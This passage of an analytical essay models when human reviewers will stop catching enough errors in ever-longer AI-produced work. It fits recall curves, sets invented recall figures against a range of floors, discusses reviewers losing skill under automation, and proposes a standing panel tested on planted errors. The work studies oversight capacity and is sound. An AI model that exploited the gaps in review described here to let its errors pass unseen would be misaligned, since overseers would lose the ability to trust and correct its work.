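The forecaster has to start with one precisely defined kind of review. "Experts checking AI research" is too vague to test, but "machine-learning engineers with five years' experience, checking the code and conclusions of an AI-run experiment" is specific enough. The forecaster then sets a fixed false-alarm rate and a recall floor, the lowest recall at which that kind of review is still useful.

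Review time could be a fixed number of hours or a share of the task's length. With a fixed eight hours, a reviewer has 12 minutes per hour of a 40-hour task but only six per hour of an 80-hour task. As tasks get longer, recall would probably fall faster with fixed review time than with proportional review time, so a result measured under one rule doesn't carry over to the other.

Next, the chosen reviewers check outputs of different lengths that contain known errors, and the forecaster fits a curve to their recall:

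log(r ÷ (1 − r)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here r is recall on work that would take a skilled person t hours, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the log-odds of a catch. For example, a recall of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 and log-odds of 0.41. The constant a is the log-odds on one-hour tasks, and the slope b is how much the log-odds drop each time task length doubles.

METR's curve for models' success has the same form. This form keeps recall between 0 and 1, but real reviewers' recall may not follow it. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch among short tasks, and they warn that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal a similar stretch among longer ones.

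The last step is to project the length of the outputs people will review. If that length is L₀ hours now and doubles every d months, and the floor is f, then

months left = d × ((a − log(f ÷ (1 − f))) ÷ b − log₂(L₀))

The first term in the outer brackets is the number of doublings from one hour to the length at which recall reaches the floor, and the second is the number from one hour to today's length. A negative answer means recall is already below the floor.

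### A hypothetical case

Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of errors in one-hour tasks and that the floor is 30%. Both recall figures are invented. Frontier tasks take 40 hours and double in length every 3.6 months, roughly the figures that Faisal reported for METR's tests. For recall to fall from 60% to 30%, its log-odds must drop by 1.25.

| Slope b | Fall in odds of a catch per doubling | Recall on 40-hour tasks | Length at which recall reaches 0.3 | When that happens |
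|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26% | 23% | 18 hours | 4 months ago |
| 0.15 | 14% | 40% | 327 hours | 11 months ahead |
| 0.10 | 10% | 47% | About 5,900 hours | 26 months ahead |

Counting from December 2026, the rows give three possible dates for when review fails: August 2026, about November 2027, and early 2029. The rows differ only in the slope of recall against length. If recall doesn't fall with length at all, it never reaches the floor.

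Testing reviewers on short tasks would do little to show which row is right. On four-hour tasks, the three slopes give recall of 45%, 53% and 55%. Researchers who tested nothing longer would have to distinguish 53% from 55% to choose between two dates 15 months apart. The bottom row also assumes the curve holds for tasks that would take one person about three years, far longer than any task researchers have used to test reviewers.

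### Carrying the uncertainty through

The projected date depends nearly as much on the floor as on the slope. The table below gives the months until recall reaches each of three floors. A negative number means recall has already reached that floor.

| Slope b | Floor 0.2 | Floor 0.3 | Floor 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | −4 | −9 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 26 | 10 |

The slope is a measurable fact about reviewers, but the floor depends on what the review is for. Two organisations could agree on all the evidence, set different floors, and expect review to fail on dates two years apart. Anyone who publishes a date should also publish the floor they used.

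The other inputs also shift the middle case, in which the slope is 0.15, the floor is 0.3 and the date is 11 months away. If task length doubled every seven months, as in the older trend, the date would be 21 months away. If recall on one-hour tasks were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the date would be about one month away, and if recall were 0.7, about 22 months away. The 2.3-fold error in task length that ErnestScribbler considered would again matter less, moving the date by about four months either way.

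Measuring the slope precisely would require testing reviewers on many errors. Suppose researchers used 100 errors in one-hour tasks and 100 in 40-hour tasks, and recall was 60% and 40%, as in the middle case. The 95% confidence interval for the date would run from about one month to more than five years away. With 1,000 errors at each length, it would run from 7 to 17 months away.

Those intervals assume that every verdict is independent, which is optimistic. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. Reviewers' verdicts may be similar, with some errors that nearly everyone catches and others that hardly anyone does. Showing the same ten errors to ten reviewers would then reveal much less than showing them 100 different errors, ten each.

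To combine the inputs, a forecaster can pick a random value for each from its plausible range, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. The useful results are the median date and the share of dates already past. An average would be misleading because a slope close to zero puts the date centuries away. For now, the results would mostly reflect the range someone chose for the slope. For example, giving the three slopes in the table equal odds produces a one-in-three chance that recall is already below 0.3, but only because the table happened to include those three.

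The trend in task length may also speed up, especially if AI accelerates AI research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the middle date would move from 11 months to 10 and the latest from 26 months to 19.

### Missing measurements

A forecaster can't replace the invented recall figures with published ones, because no published series tracks comparable experts reviewing the work of successive model generations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight comes from before AI agents could work on long tasks.

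Even a proper series could mislead. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has repeatedly matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 relative to the professionals in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. A straight line through those scores would put the bots another 3.5 points behind every quarter. Instead, they were only 1.25 points behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer, a statistical tie. Someone extrapolating from the earlier year of data would have predicted a widening gap, when in fact it narrowed. The questions and the bots change between rounds, however, so the scores aren't a clean measure of progress.

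Researchers also know least about which outputs are wrong in the work that people find hardest to review. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. Substituting a solution back into its equation is a bounded check because it takes little effort and has a definite end. Judging whether a mathematical model suits an unfamiliar problem is unbounded and takes about as much competence as doing the work. The paper argues that AI is most useful for the tasks that have no bounded check.

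Errors missed by the experts who establish the ground truth would bias the slope. Suppose a long research report contains 20 errors, but the experts find only 12. If reviewers catch six of those 12 and none of the others, their recall appears to be 50% when it is really 30%. The share of errors that the experts miss probably grows with task length, which would make the measured slope too shallow and the forecast date too late. The experts would often miss the same systematic errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to miss.

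Test designers also prefer tasks that a computer can score, which Naam describes as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America explains. The length of task that models can complete is therefore probably growing faster for scoreable work than for other work, which would make a forecast based on scoreable tasks too early for other work. But reviewers probably also catch more errors in scoreable work, which would make the same forecast too late. There isn't enough evidence to say which bias is larger.

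### What task length leaves out

The same mistake can occur in a one-hour or a 40-hour task, and mistakes within a single task can differ greatly in how easy they are to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four. Each extra point raised the log-odds of a catch by about 0.55. In the middle hypothetical case, task length would have to shrink 13-fold to have the same effect.

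Programming tasks of similar length vary even more. Dissanayake and colleagues had programmers oversee a coding agent on short tasks, and the share who resolved the problem ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A slope fitted to a few tasks at each length could easily reflect which errors those tasks happened to contain.

Planting the same kinds of errors in projects of every length would help, but it would leave out errors that only long projects have, such as a conclusion that contradicts an assumption made weeks earlier. Length may also be a poor predictor of reviewers' success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks was only weakly related to AI success on them, and a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. There's little reason to assume that length would predict reviewers' success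 any better.

Researchers have no agreed scale for capability, and the choice of scale can decide the forecast. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in one-hour tasks and 50% in eight-hour tasks. If the log-odds of catching an error fall by the same amount with each doubling of task length, the catch rate reaches 30% at about 617 hours, a little over 14 months from now. If they fall by the same amount with each additional hour, it reaches 30% at about 23 hours, which models have already passed. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. Testing reviewers on 40-hour tasks would distinguish them, but forecasts for tasks longer than any tested would still depend on the choice of scale.

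### Changing reviewers, different fields

The hypothetical case assumes reviewers' skills stay constant, but they may decline as reviewers come to rely on AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. After the clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. If patients were equally likely to have adenomas before and after, doctors had begun to miss about a fifth of the cases they would once have caught. The study couldn't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or in doctors' effort.

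In the middle case, a loss of that size would bring the date from 11 months away to about two. Reviewers in that case catch 40% of errors in 40-hour tasks, and losing a fifth of that would leave them catching 32%.

Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that decides how much practice to give its reviewers. With a very good automated checker, the organisation gives them no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it keeps its reviewers in practice and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These results are simulated, but they suggest that unaided recall could fall fastest where AI review works best. Reviewers might also improve as they learn the errors an AI model tends to make, which would delay the projected date.

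Fields will reach their floors at different times because they differ in how long tasks are, how fast they are growing and how visible the errors are. A single date for all AI work could hide a failure in part of it. Suppose half of a company's 40-hour outputs have a slope of 0.30 and the other half a slope of 0.10. Overall recall is 35%, which is above the floor, even though reviewers catch only 23% of the errors in the first half. A forecaster should give a separate date for each kind of work, even if that leaves less data for each one.

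### Forecasts that bear on the date

No published forecast seems to predict when reviewers' recall will fall below a stated level. The closest ones predict when AI will outperform human researchers.

The most relevant forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. All of its forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

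Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The earliest is the median from the group's main model, counting only simulated futures in which AI is already speeding up progress as much as METR's data suggest. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. The latest date came from employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

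METR's data were also the main reason the group changed its mind. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily mark the point when human review fails. Its experiments might be easy to check, or reviewers might have started missing most errors long before. The forecast makes a doubling time longer than 3.6 months look less likely, at least for AI research, but it doesn't help estimate the slope.

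The group's dates have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This was partly because Kokotajlo had shortened the tasks that the system must complete 80% of the time from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

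Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. A recall forecast has a similar weakness, because people can disagree about the floor. But once they agree on one, they can test reviewers to see whether recall has reached it, whereas nobody can test which time horizon an automated coder needs until such a coder exists.

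### How past forecasts did

Most forecasts of recent AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

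Some of the misses were very large. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd credits AI with solving one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the machine-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

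Todd blames some of the errors on splitting the difference between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. A forecaster here who wasn't sure whether task length doubles every 3.6 months or every seven might likewise choose 5.3, which would move the middle date from 11 months to 16.

Some forecasts have been too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, AI takes over AI research unusually quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is too fast by the same amount, a superhuman researcher predicted for September 2027 would arrive around the end of that year.

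Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. That matters because reviewers see only the work people give to AI. A model that can do a 300-hour project doesn't make review harder at a company that only asks it for small changes. So the forecasting record is a good reason to expect models to handle longer tasks soon, but a weaker reason to expect reviewers to receive such work at the same pace. The record contains no forecasts of how well people catch errors, so we can't use it to correct the slope.

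### A standing panel of reviewers

The most useful new measurement would come from having a fixed panel of experts review work from the latest models every few months, without AI help and under the same time limits each time. Some of the work would contain planted or machine-confirmed errors, and some would be clean so that organisers could measure false alarms.

No group appears to run a panel like this. The closest proposal is from Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They suggest giving an automated checking tool to teams in random order, then repeatedly testing everyone's ability to find errors without it. Comparing teams that received the tool at different times would show whether using it weakens people's skills.

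Nuclear power offers a precedent. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require licensed reactor operators to take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Operators who work too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to full duty.

Gan and Gan would keep the test cases comparable over time because they want to know whether people are changing. A forecast also has to track how the models' errors are changing, so each round would need two sets of work, one from a large bank assembled at the start and one from the newest models. The panel would never see the same item from the bank twice. Suppose recall starts at 60% on both sets, and a year later is 55% on the bank and 42% on the new work. The log-odds have fallen by 0.20 on the bank and 0.73 on the new work, so a little over a quarter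 of the decline on the new work comes from changes in the reviewers and the rest from changes in the work.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors escaped every system, and in each case Litvak had deleted a piece of information from a paper. The papers and errors are public, so researchers could give the same test to psychologists who hadn't seen the answers.

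People could also do the task that Lijo gave an AI reviewer, checking short financial briefs for planted errors such as transposed digits or a number from the wrong company. A program scores every corrected brief. For mathematics, organisers could take a computer-verified proof, change a step so that the theorem no longer follows, and ask mathematicians to review the altered proof written in ordinary prose. For AI research, Gan and Gan suggest planting an unsuitable statistical test, a sign error, or test data in a model's training data.

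Planted errors show only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The organisers could partly fix this by keeping all the models' original outputs and rescoring the reviews when new errors were found. They would also need to replace a few panel members each round, because experts who take the same kind of test four times a year may become better at it than ordinary reviewers. Finally, they would have to decide how many errors to plant, since a high rate saves time but makes errors more common than in real work, which probably raises recall.

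Small rounds would detect only large changes. Gan and Gan calculate that a round of 100 cases with an error and 100 clean ones would estimate sensitivity, d′, with a standard error of about 0.25 in their example. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a fall in recall from 40% to 30% lowers d′ by 0.27, so the panel could easily miss it from one round to the next. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, and pooling several rounds would reduce it further.

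Even one round could rule out some dates, though. The three slopes in the hypothetical case give recall of 23%, 40% and 47% on 40-hour tasks today. If recall on one-hour tasks were already known to be 60%, about 100 errors would usually be enough to tell 23% from 40%. With five errors per output and eight hours per review, that would take 160 hours of expert time, plus about as much again for clean outputs. Telling 40% from 47% would take around 450 errors and 720 hours, not counting clean outputs.
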